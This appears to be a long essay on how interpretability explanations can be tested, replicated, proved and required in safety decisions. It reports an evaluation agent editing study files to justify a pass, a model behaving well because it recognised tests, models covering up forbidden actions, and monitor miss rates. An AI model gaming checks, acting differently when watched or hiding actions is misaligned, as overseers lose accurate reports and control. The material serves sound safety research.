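The team should publish and date both the explanation and a method for deriving forecasts from it. The date alone proves little when the model already exists, so somebody else should write the test sentences and keep them hidden. The team can then either submit a program that makes the forecasts or receive the sentences and commit to its forecasts before anyone runs the model on them. The test should include sentences on which the explanation predicts success, because a team that forecasts only failures will score well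 on any weak model.

Forecasts should be probabilities, so that the score can reward well-judged confidence. A common choice is the Brier score,

B = average of (f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability of an error and o is 1 if the error occurs and 0 if not. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Imagine 100 hidden sentences. The pronoun is far away in 40 of them, and the model gets 32 of these wrong. It also gets 8 of the other 60 wrong.

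| Forecaster | Pronoun far away | Pronoun close | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with the explanation | 80% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Same team, overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.16 |
| Someone who knows only the overall error rate | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |

The team easily beats the third forecaster, but that comparison is too weak, because a person who has read some of the model's ordinary translations may also have noticed that distant pronouns cause mistakes. The team should be compared with a forecaster who sees only the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines behavioural study as work with pairs of inputs and outputs that treats the model as a black box. The behavioural forecaster could be a person, a language model or a simple classifier, and should get as much time and as many trial runs as the team. If this forecaster also scores 0.13, the explanation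 may still be true, but the test gives no evidence that looking inside the model helped.

An opponent who sees only a model's outputs might lose in a case like the bracket models. All of them behaved almost identically on familiar strings, so those outputs gave no basis for a forecast. If the opponent may also try strings such as `())(`, a few runs will reveal the rule. Looking inside a model is therefore most valuable for situations that people cannot easily try beforehand or have not thought of. Such situations are hard to build a test around, because the people who write the hidden inputs have to think of them first.

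### Is a correct forecast enough?

Li and colleagues describe their aim as *instrumentalist*, so they accept explanations that predict a model's behaviour without identifying its causes. *Realists* want an explanation to describe things that exist and cause the behaviour. On the realist view, the head that predicted nesting while working against it is like a barometer, which predicts storms without causing them. Realists would regard the head as a by-product whose correct predictions explain nothing about how the model judges brackets.

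Instrumentalists can reply that causal tests have not settled much either, since several explanations are often consistent with the same ablation result. Li and colleagues point out that geneticists learn much from correlations, such as the one between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. Gene-editing experiments can mislead, because the editing may disturb other processes in the cell. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the bracket study, had already challenged the idea that only interventions can explain behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes prediction the goal of training. One network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone.

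The traditional argument for realism is that a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Lakatos, too, gave a research programme credit when its new predictions came true. The bracket models show the risk of relying on this argument too quickly. The idea that certain heads carry out the nesting rule led to a correct prediction about unfamiliar strings, but some of those heads turned out to work against the rule. The prediction succeeded because such heads tend to develop in models that learn nesting, which is a fact about how models train, not about what the heads do.

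The difference between a cause and a by-product matters most when somebody changes the model. A buyer choosing between two finished models can use a by-product as a guide, as long as the models resemble those on which researchers established the link. A developer who wants to remove the behaviour can't rely on it, because training the sign-matching heads away might strengthen the nesting rule and would also remove the indicator that revealed it. Li and colleagues needed a large population of models with known behaviour to show that their indicator was reliable, and no such population exists for a single large model. Without one, evidence that a feature causes the behaviour would be one of the few reasons to expect the forecast to hold on untried inputs.

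## Letting outsiders check the result

Outsiders can check a forecast about what a model will write just by running it, but they need its weights and much of what the original researchers used to study it to check a claim about its activations.

### What a second team needs

Suppose researchers report that one numbered feature of an autoencoder responds to doctors, and that removing it makes medical words less likely. Each item they release would allow a different check:

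| Item | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model's weights | Compute activations on any text and repeat the interventions |
| The autoencoder | Examine the same feature, which a retrained autoencoder may not contain |
| Test passages and the rule for choosing them | Recompute the scores, look for giveaways and collect new passages of the same kind |
| Code, software versions and settings | Reproduce the numbers and find choices that the paper doesn't mention |
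| Prompts and versions of the models that wrote and scored the label | Repeat the labelling |
| The original plan and the failed runs | See whether the claim changed and how many attempts came before the success |

The last row is the easiest to leave out, because no published number depends on it. But a good score is weaker evidence for a label if the researchers tried 50 labels and reported the best one.

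Biologists published a list of this kind in 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for interpretability.

### Rerunning, repeating and extending a study

People use "replication" for several checks. The simplest is to rerun the original code on the original data. This shows whether the released material produces the published numbers, but if the code contains a mistake, it will produce the same wrong numbers. A team that repeats the experiment with its own code and new inputs has a better chance of noticing the mistake. Testing the claim on another model shows how widely it holds.

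An AI research agent had to explain how a model completes acronyms, and it reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its circuit's quality. Its code used only the first 20 examples, a limit the report did not mention. Rerunning that code should give 0.66 again, but a second agent that followed the written instructions used all the examples and got 0.72. This made the circuit look slightly better, but the report had not described the method that produced its 0.66.

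An explanation that fails on another model can still be correct for the model it was first tested on. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that carries out interpretability research. The system studied questions about people with false beliefs, such as James, who thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. In the language model Pythia-1B, setting one attention head to zero cut accuracy on questions about what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34. Other heads mattered for questions about the facts. The system reported a similar division in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, a separate family of models. If OLMo had shown no such division, the finding about Pythia-1B would still stand, but the claim that language models in general work this way would not.

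"Head 1 in layer 4" doesn't identify the corresponding head in another model, so a second team testing the claim there has to restate it as "some head does this". The team should choose the head using one set of questions and test it on a different set.

### An agent that runs the code

Few reviewers have time to run a study's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents they built to do it for them. The agents compare a study's conclusions with its plan, code and results, repeat its experiments, and try its findings on new models or data.

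Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability studies, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Half of the AI-produced studies were replications of published work, and the other half addressed open questions, such as which circuit detects sarcasm. Over 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether their parts fitted together.

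The first figure does not mean that 90% of the results were wrong, because the reproducibility checks also cover repetitive code and count some errors that the research agent fixed a few lines later. The scoring was also strict, since a study passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of MechEvalAgent. Suppose there are eight checks and MechEvalAgent has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound study on each. If its errors are independent, 71% of sound studies will fail at least one check in three runs. If it makes the same errors in every run, 34% will.

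Some of the failures were serious. One AI-written study of the Mary-and-John task concluded that its results "strongly supported" a circuit, but that circuit slightly favored the wrong name when run alone. In another, removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. One human-written repository lacked the code for two of the published analyses, and another contained a file that would not open.

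For comparison, three of the researchers checked the studies by hand, with one person per study, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. If all the problems are real and the two searches were independent, we can estimate the total as

87 × (67 + 51) / 67 ≈ 153,

which is about 15 more than the two found between them. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the same obvious problems. The 20 problems that only people found include a score of 0.13 that a study presented as an average over several tasks, although it came from a single one.

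MechEvalAgent's verdicts agreed with the human ones more than 80% of the time. For versions that could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average, no better than a coin toss. This was partly because these versions marked too many items as failed. In early trials, the full version was sometimes too lenient and edited a study's files to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files.

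### Reproducing a paper from its claim alone

Wang, Fang and colleagues set a harder task by giving Mechanist one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers but withholding the papers and their code, so the system had to design its own experiments. Three human experts scored it at 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. It scored roughly 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code, a general coding agent. Its overall score on the safety papers was only 67%.

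These scores measure how well Mechanist ran the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. One criterion gives credit for reaching the original paper's conclusion or plausibly explaining a difference, so a system might score well by agreeing with a false claim. Mechanist's language model may also have been trained on some of the papers, which contain the expected answers.

A new experimental design avoids repeating the original team's mistakes, but if the result contradicts the paper, either the claim or the new design may be at fault, which is the problem Duhem described. Running the original code as well would help to find out why the results differ.

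### Review after publication

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper once, before anyone else has tried to repeat it. Later findings often stay in a forum thread or a private message. A commenter on *Where are the AI safety replications* describes repeating a well-known experiment in which training a model on insecure code made it misbehave more generally. The commenter removed one type of example from the training data and found that the effect remained, but had mentioned this only in a comment on Twitter.

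Lan and colleagues want to collect such results on a shared platform, where researchers could add reproductions, failed reproductions and criticisms at any time. Experts would turn recurring points into guidelines, such as running every method on a random network. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, so readers could see, for example, which later arguments for superposition relied on the supposed car feature among dog neurons.

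Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, and warn that a study could pass a checklist and still be poor. They also admit that the platform would be of little use without participants. Recruiting them is a serious obstacle, because replicating other people's work rarely leads to a publication. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a full-time replication team, argues for checking papers before a lot of other research depends on them.

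Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, ran a fellowship for this work in summer 2026. Fellows found incomplete code and settings that differed from those in the papers, and writing up a result sometimes took longer than the engineering. Once an experiment works, though, running it on a new model usually costs less than $5,000, so the group plans to repeat selected experiments when companies release new models. Some of its examples test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, and these require only the model's output. A new model's training data may include a description of such an experiment, and the model may then recognise it. Repeating a feature or circuit study requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

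### Explanations as proofs

Even a perfect replication covers only the inputs tested. A *compact proof* uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the model over all possible inputs, and anyone with the weights can check the proof by running a program.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the method with 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, so a computer can establish a model's exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof has to rule out errors on sequences that haven't been tried, which requires some knowledge of how the model works.

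The explanation is that the model's single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number that gets the most. Gross and colleagues built proofs that use different amounts of this explanation. The "cubic" proof uses only the general structure of such a model, which guarantees that checking simple sequences is enough. For example, to show that the model handles 5, 9, 40, 12, the proof checks sequences that contain 40, end in 12 and otherwise use only one other number from the list. The "sub-cubic" proof also uses the claim that attention depends mainly on a number's size.

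| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The program that checks the proof must never overstate the accuracy, even when the explanation is false. A wrong explanation can therefore only weaken the guarantee. Readers have to trust the mathematical argument that the program never overstates the accuracy, but they do not have to trust the person who proposed the explanation. How much of the explanation a proof uses also matters. Among the short proofs, the cubic proof gives the best guarantee, but it provides little information about whether attention grows with a number's size.

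Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks that combine two shuffles of five cards. The proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs on which some of the lead must remain.

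If the idealised network leads by 3 and the real one can reduce this by at most 2, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 4, the program counts the input as an error, even though the network may answer correctly. The idealised network is so symmetrical that its lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the second step needs only one calculation. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

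The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor guarantees, they found that many departed from the explanation in one of two ways. The guarantee averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that did neither. The researchers thus learned from the failed proofs that they did not yet understand some of the networks, which their other evidence had not shown.

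### Why proofs do not yet reach large models

The main obstacle is that small errors add up. An explanation never matches a network exactly, and a proof has to assume that the errors at different layers combine in the worst possible way. If a layer can multiply an earlier error by at most K and adds a new error e, the limit on the total error after layer l is

ε_l = K ε_{l−1} + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After ten layers it is over 100. In a real network, most of these errors might cancel out, but a proof can rely on that only if somebody can explain why.

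Someone also has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. The method gives a meaningful limit on the error within a single neuron layer of a small story-writing model. For the whole model, the errors are too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

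Other researchers try to prove less. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a program called a solver checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple written rule on every input in a stated range. If it doesn't, the solver can return an input on which they differ, and anyone can confirm this by running both on that input. When researchers replace blocks of a model with simpler versions, *BlockCert* (2025) attaches a checkable certificate to each replaced block.

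In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied how far a sparse autoencoder or similar replacement can deviate from the layer it imitates when someone rewords the input. They first compared the lists of the 20 most active features before and after rewording. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two, so lists with 10 features in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap to an average of 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoder. An auditor who relied on the feature labels could therefore reach different conclusions about two sentences with nearly the same meaning.

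Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed limit on the replacement's error. At one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder with this limit in mind lowered the limit by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee that a feature would stay on the list for only two or three of the top 20. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed after 21% of the single-word replacements. The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time, because the checking programs can't yet follow a whole range of inputs through the full model.

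Some of the other guarantees cover even smaller systems. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies attention mechanisms across up to four layers of an artificial transformer. The model in its example of using a certificate to decide which parts to remove has only 1,218 parameters. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), proofs of accuracy and provably faithful circuits remain limited to small models.

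### What outsiders can check in a closed model

A proof also requires the weights, and the companies behind the most capable models usually keep those private. Someone who wants to check an explanation of such a model may have anything from the published paper to almost everything its developers have:

| Access | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The paper only | Whether the numbers are consistent and the conclusions follow from them |
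| Queries to the model | Predictions about what the model writes |
| Activations on chosen inputs | Whether a label, a probe or decoded text holds up on new examples |
| Full weights | Effects of interventions, circuits, and comparisons with randomised copies |
| Training data and earlier versions | Where a behaviour came from and when it appeared |

A reader can find a problem from the paper alone. Wang, Fang and colleagues write that accuracy on factual questions "remains at 0.71" after they disable the head for other people's beliefs, but it starts at 0.78 in their next experiment. Either the first intervention lowered accuracy or the two experiments used different questions, and only someone with the code and data could find out which.

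Outsiders can test a model's behavior without its weights, but they need the weights to check which attention heads are responsible. Mechanist found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models confuse facts with other people's beliefs, which anyone can test by asking the models questions. It looked for the heads responsible only in Pythia and OLMo, because their developers have released weights from throughout training.

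Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Anthropic's explanation, that the model inferred that the user was a Russian speaker, draws on almost every level of access. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded activations, searched the training data and changed the prompt. The original prompt mentioned vodka, which might have suggested Russian, so they replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the decoded text named the new language well before the model used it.

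The champagne test only requires typing in a new prompt, but outsiders cannot repeat it on the same model because the behaviour occurred in early versions of Opus 4.6, before its training was complete. They have to rely on Anthropic for both the original observation and the explanation.

Anthropic repeated another finding on a second model. Its researchers first reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans the rhyme in the couplet about the carrot, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found the same in Opus 4.6 using decoded text. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model or method. However, the replication was not independent, because several people worked on both studies.

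### The same tools on open models

Companies can make a method public without releasing the model they used it on. Anthropic has done this with attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders. For the latter, it released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, and people can try them on Neuronpedia.

Outsiders have used these releases to check the decoded text. Lek and colleagues found that the inputs did not support most of the claims in the text, and Dingeto found that changing specific facts in it rarely affected the reconstruction. Both results are reasons to read any such text carefully, including text decoded from Claude. But neither shows how often the text decoded from Opus 4.6 is wrong, because error rates differed considerably even between the open models.

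These releases thus let outsiders check claims about the method, but not claims about Claude. Outsiders can test whether decoded text tends to contain made-up details, and whether it can reveal a state that somebody planted in an open model. Tests on an open model cannot show whether Opus 4.6 took that user for a Russian speaker.

### Reviewers who see more than the public

A company can also show private evidence to an outside reviewer. The research organisation METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. These reports contain broad arguments about safety, not explanations of particular features, but a similar arrangement could work for such explanations.

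For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published METR's review and an internal one alongside their own conclusions in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In a March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and nonpublic evidence separately, so readers can see which parts of the review they could check themselves.

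Readers also need to know whether the withheld evidence would have changed the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that "no additional redacted information" was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. In May, METR (2026) revised its review of another Anthropic report and published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its judgement changed.

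A reviewer of this kind can catch invented numbers, missing controls and conclusions that go beyond the private evidence. This is better than relying on the company's word, but it falls short of Piccinini's standard, because if only one group has access, nobody can tell whether a second group would agree with it. The company may also decide who gets access and what they see, and a reviewer who needs the company's permission for the next review may hesitate to criticise it.

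How a reviewer obtains the evidence matters as much as the amount. Anthropic estimated that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. Examples picked by the company could not test that estimate. If the reviewer draws 40 prompts at random from the same kind of material, the graphs should give satisfying insight for about 10 of them, and a much lower number would count against the estimate.

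Outsiders could take part in such a review without seeing the weights. They could write test inputs and publish a pass mark, and the reviewer could run the tests inside the company and report every result. A second reviewer could independently repeat a random sample of the tests. Both reviewers could also run the same procedure on an open model, where anyone could check their work. The public would still have to trust the reviewers about the closed model, but it would have evidence of how accurately they carry out the procedure.

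## Whether testable predictions should be required

Researchers who fix a pass mark in advance, or let outsiders repeat their tests, do so voluntarily. Journals and conferences could require these practices for publication. AI companies could require them for any explanation they cite in a release decision, and regulators could require them by law.

### Journals and conferences

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires authors to fill in a checklist on topics including limitations, error bars and reproducibility. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. No question on the checklist covers what result would refute an explanation. Lin and Liu's proposed section on identification assumptions and Lan and colleagues' proposed auditing guidelines would come closer to covering this.

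Other fields have stricter rules. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that were not registered before patients enrolled. Some psychology journals accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result.

A journal's rules would miss much of the most influential interpretability research, because companies publish it themselves. Anthropic's papers on attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, for example, appeared on its own website.

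### Companies deciding on a release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the decoded text suggested when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They present these checks as their own validation of the case studies, not as a standard an explanation had to meet before counting in the decision.

Companies sometimes set themselves measurable goals in advance. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company promised in February that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method for getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat everything found by the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026.

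This goal had a date and a comparison, and it could have failed, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. But success depended on a report of whether the internal findings were more substantial "in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic made that judgement itself. A similar goal for interpretability would need a numerical target and an outside judge.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

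The European Union's AI Act sets some of its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must write technical documentation. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must explain its decisions to the people they affect. Other rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude.

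The AI Act's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must contain. *Explanation Multiplicity* quotes the relevant parts, and Article 86, from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Provider | "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Provider | An assessment of the technical measures that help people interpret the outputs |
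| Article 86(1) | Deployer | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the documentation duty until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated articles, does not list it among the exceptions. It probably helps few people yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

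Neither provision mentions activations, features or circuits. The closest wording is "the relevance of the different parameters", also in point 2(b). In machine learning, parameters usually means weights, but a provider could take it to mean the inputs or settings that matter most. Annex IV also requires dated and signed test reports, but these cover properties such as accuracy and robustness, not whether the provider has described the system's logic correctly.

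A provider could therefore comply without looking inside the model. Mahale found that defensible analyses of the same model often contradict each other, so if a provider did file a circuit as its explanation, another defensible analysis might contradict it.

An explanation under Article 86 can be testable without access to the system's internals. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the system rejected her because her income was too low. This implies that the system would have accepted the same application with a high enough income, which the bank can check by rerunning the application with a higher figure. Article 86 does not require an explanation to pass such a test.

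The European Union's AI Office could use its powers to test an explanation, though nothing requires it to. It can order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and explanations of them, and it can appoint independent experts. Providers that build on another company's model may not have the weights, so the amended AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance.

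### Why a clean result has to be refutable

The case for requiring testable predictions is clearest when a company uses an explanation to argue that a model is safe. If no observation could have contradicted the explanation, the company could have given the same one for a dangerous model, so the explanation is not evidence that this model is safe.

Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous hidden objective, and an inspection finds nothing wrong with 95% of the harmless models. How much a clean result means depends on how often the inspection also finds nothing wrong with a dangerous one:

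| Dangerous models that get a clean result | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the inspection is useless, no matter how detailed its explanation of the model is. Only testing the inspection on models known to be dangerous can show which row applies.

An alarm can be informative even when a clean result is not. In the second row, the inspection raises an alarm for 20% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones, so an alarm increases the chance of danger from 5% to 17%. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." A requirement should therefore be stricter for explanations that reassure than for those that raise a suspicion.

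The same reasoning applies to decisions about people. If a rejected applicant receives an explanation that no evidence could contradict, they have no way to show that the decision was a mistake.

### Freedom to explore

The call for tolerance towards a young field also applies to formal requirements. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts (2025) wants the field to continue in the same "creative, chaotic way", with wild experiments alongside careful theory. He has seen several subjects go from obscure to central, including neural networks, and worries about steering people away from ideas that turn out to matter.

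A rule that covers only explanations used to support a decision would not restrict that freedom. Researchers can also publish early ideas if they label them clearly. Anthropic's team does this in *Circuits Updates*, where Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. The team asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting.

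People who cite a finding tend to leave out the label that marks it as preliminary. A company that relies on such a finding in a safety report should have to repeat the label there or do the missing tests.

### Easy predictions and empty checklists

A company that has to make a prediction will prefer one it expects to come true. It might make five predictions, four of them almost certain to succeed, and report that 80% came true. Even someone who reports everything openly can make predictions that are too easy, as McCann did by setting bars that any result would clear.

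For each prediction, companies should have to report how often a false explanation would pass the test, using null models and planted cases to estimate this. They should also have to name the most plausible rival explanation. Someone who doubts the company's explanation should choose some of the test inputs. If a rival explanation or a random network would also pass the test, the prediction can stay in the report, but it shouldn't count as evidence.

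Checklists have a related weakness. An author can truthfully tick "we compared our method with a null model" after choosing a null model that was easy to beat, and readers may trust the finding more because of the tick. This is a serious objection to any rule that officials enforce by looking at forms. The risk is smaller if the checker can rerun part of the work and publishes both the scores and a list of what nobody tested, because companies would then have to expect that someone might find out how easy a test was.

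### Rigorous tests of unimportant claims

An engineer might also object that a claim can be precise, falsifiable and well tested but still useless. For example, a label for a "doctors" feature could pass every test of precision and recall even though nobody can yet use it to find or repair a fault in the model. If journals rewarded such results, researchers might choose small, simple claims because they are easy to test.

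Potts illustrates what mattered in practice with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic in 2025, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations for any of this. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, with interpretability in support.

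A requirement for testable predictions should start from the decision being made rather than the explanation. A company that bases its decision only on behavioural tests has no explanation to test. If it also cites an explanation, the test should cover the part that the decision depends on. For a tool that is supposed to reveal hidden triggers, researchers can plant triggers in several models and compare how many triggers people find with and without the tool. This test is as rigorous as a label score, and its result helps people decide whether to rely on the tool.

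### Trust earned by results

Some researchers argue that people can trust a tool based on its results, even if nobody can correctly explain its mechanism. For example, doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

The two best-known company teams have moved in this direction. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

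Anthropic's reasons are practical. Its models and others have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so someone has to investigate why. Reading what a model writes may also become less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic now uses such tools in some of its monitors.

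Neel Nanda describes an influential success in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to behave perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but when researchers suppressed an internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%. They did not need to identify a circuit to see that the first score was too good. The explanation that Sonnet had behaved well *because* it recognised the tests still needs a control, since it predicts that suppressing random directions by the same amount would raise the rate less.

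Blind trials can also give people reason to trust interpretability tools. In an auditing game, Anthropic planted an objective in a model, and four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective investigated the model with various tools. Three teams found it. The result is evidence for the tools they used because the teams could have failed, as one did.

The argument from results does not remove the need for predictions, since "this monitor catches most cases" is itself a prediction. How strongly a good record supports it depends on the number of cases. If a monitor catches all n planted cases, the highest miss rate still compatible with this at the 95% level is

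1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 30 cases this is 9.5%, and for 300 it is 1%. Both figures assume that real cases resemble the planted ones. Users can't be sure of that without knowing something about why the monitor works, and it may stop working on a new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

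The argument also doesn't cover everything on Anthropic's new list. A monitor can be useful even if the words it produces are partly wrong, but an investigation into why a model attacked a real system has to identify the correct cause, because developers will use the answer to decide what to change.

Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, considers the tools too unreliable for now to serve as a primary line of defence. Given that judgement from inside the company, an explanation from such a tool should not be the main reason for releasing a model.

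### A minimal requirement for one claim

Suppose a company wants to release a model that almost never misbehaves in safety tests. The company claims that the model isn't behaving well just because it recognises the tests. As evidence, it has found a direction D in the model's activations that seems to carry this recognition, and it says the model still behaves well when D is suppressed. A minimal requirement might look like this, with invented numbers:

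| Part | For this claim |
|---|---|
| Prediction | With D suppressed, the model still hardly ever misbehaves |
| Pass mark | Misbehaviour in at most 2 of 500 new scenarios, each run once |
| Null model | Suppressing D reduces the model's remarks about being tested more than suppressing any of 20 random directions |
| Rival | D stands for artificial-looking prompts, and the model recognises tests in some other way |
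| Test of the rival | In a copy trained to misbehave unless it recognises a test, suppressing D causes misbehaviour in at least 250 of the 500 scenarios |
| Materials released | To the reviewer: weights, D and all runs. To the public: the dated plan, code, every score, and the scenarios after the test |
| Who checks | An outside reviewer writes the scenarios, trains the copy and runs the tests |

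The pass mark is fairly strict. If the scenarios are independent, a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of them once D is suppressed passes 99% of the time. A model that misbehaves in 1% passes 12% of the time, and one with Sonnet 4.5's rate of 8% almost never passes.

But passing alone would not show that D is involved in recognising tests, because if D were unrelated, suppressing it would change nothing and the model would get a perfect score. So the company also has to show that suppressing D works on the copy. If it doesn't work, the result is inconclusive, because the copy may have learned to recognise tests in a different way. The company then can't cite the claim in its release decision, though the claim may still be true.

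The company should state in the plan what it will conclude from each possible result. The preregistration of *Explanation Multiplicity* is a good example to follow. It included two abstracts, one for each direction the result might take, and a running log recorded every later change and whether it came before or after the relevant result.

### What should depend on the stakes

Few claims need all of this. The requirement should grow with the harm that a false explanation could do:

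| Use of the explanation | What to require |
|---|---|
| Discussion among researchers | A label saying that it is preliminary |
| Published finding | A prediction, a pass mark, a null model, a rival, and materials for repeating the test |
| Alarm that starts an investigation | Measured rates of false alarms and misses |
| Public account of why a model caused harm | An intervention that removes the behaviour, and tests of rival causes |
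| Decision about a person | A statement of what would have changed the decision, which the person can have checked |
| Release of a powerful model | Everything in the sample requirement, repeated for each new version |

The pass mark also has to reflect how widely people will use the model. A misbehaviour rate of 0.1% may be acceptable in a small trial, but in a million similar situations it means about 1,000 incidents.

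Journals could adopt the second row now, since it requires little more than careful authors already provide. For releases, companies are best placed to begin, because they have the weights and already run audits. Regulators have less reason to demand an explanation of internals from every provider, because the methods are not reliable enough and a legal duty would produce many explanations that nobody could test. They could instead let companies leave such explanations out of their safety cases, but require any company that includes one to also file a prediction that could have refuted it and the result of testing that prediction.
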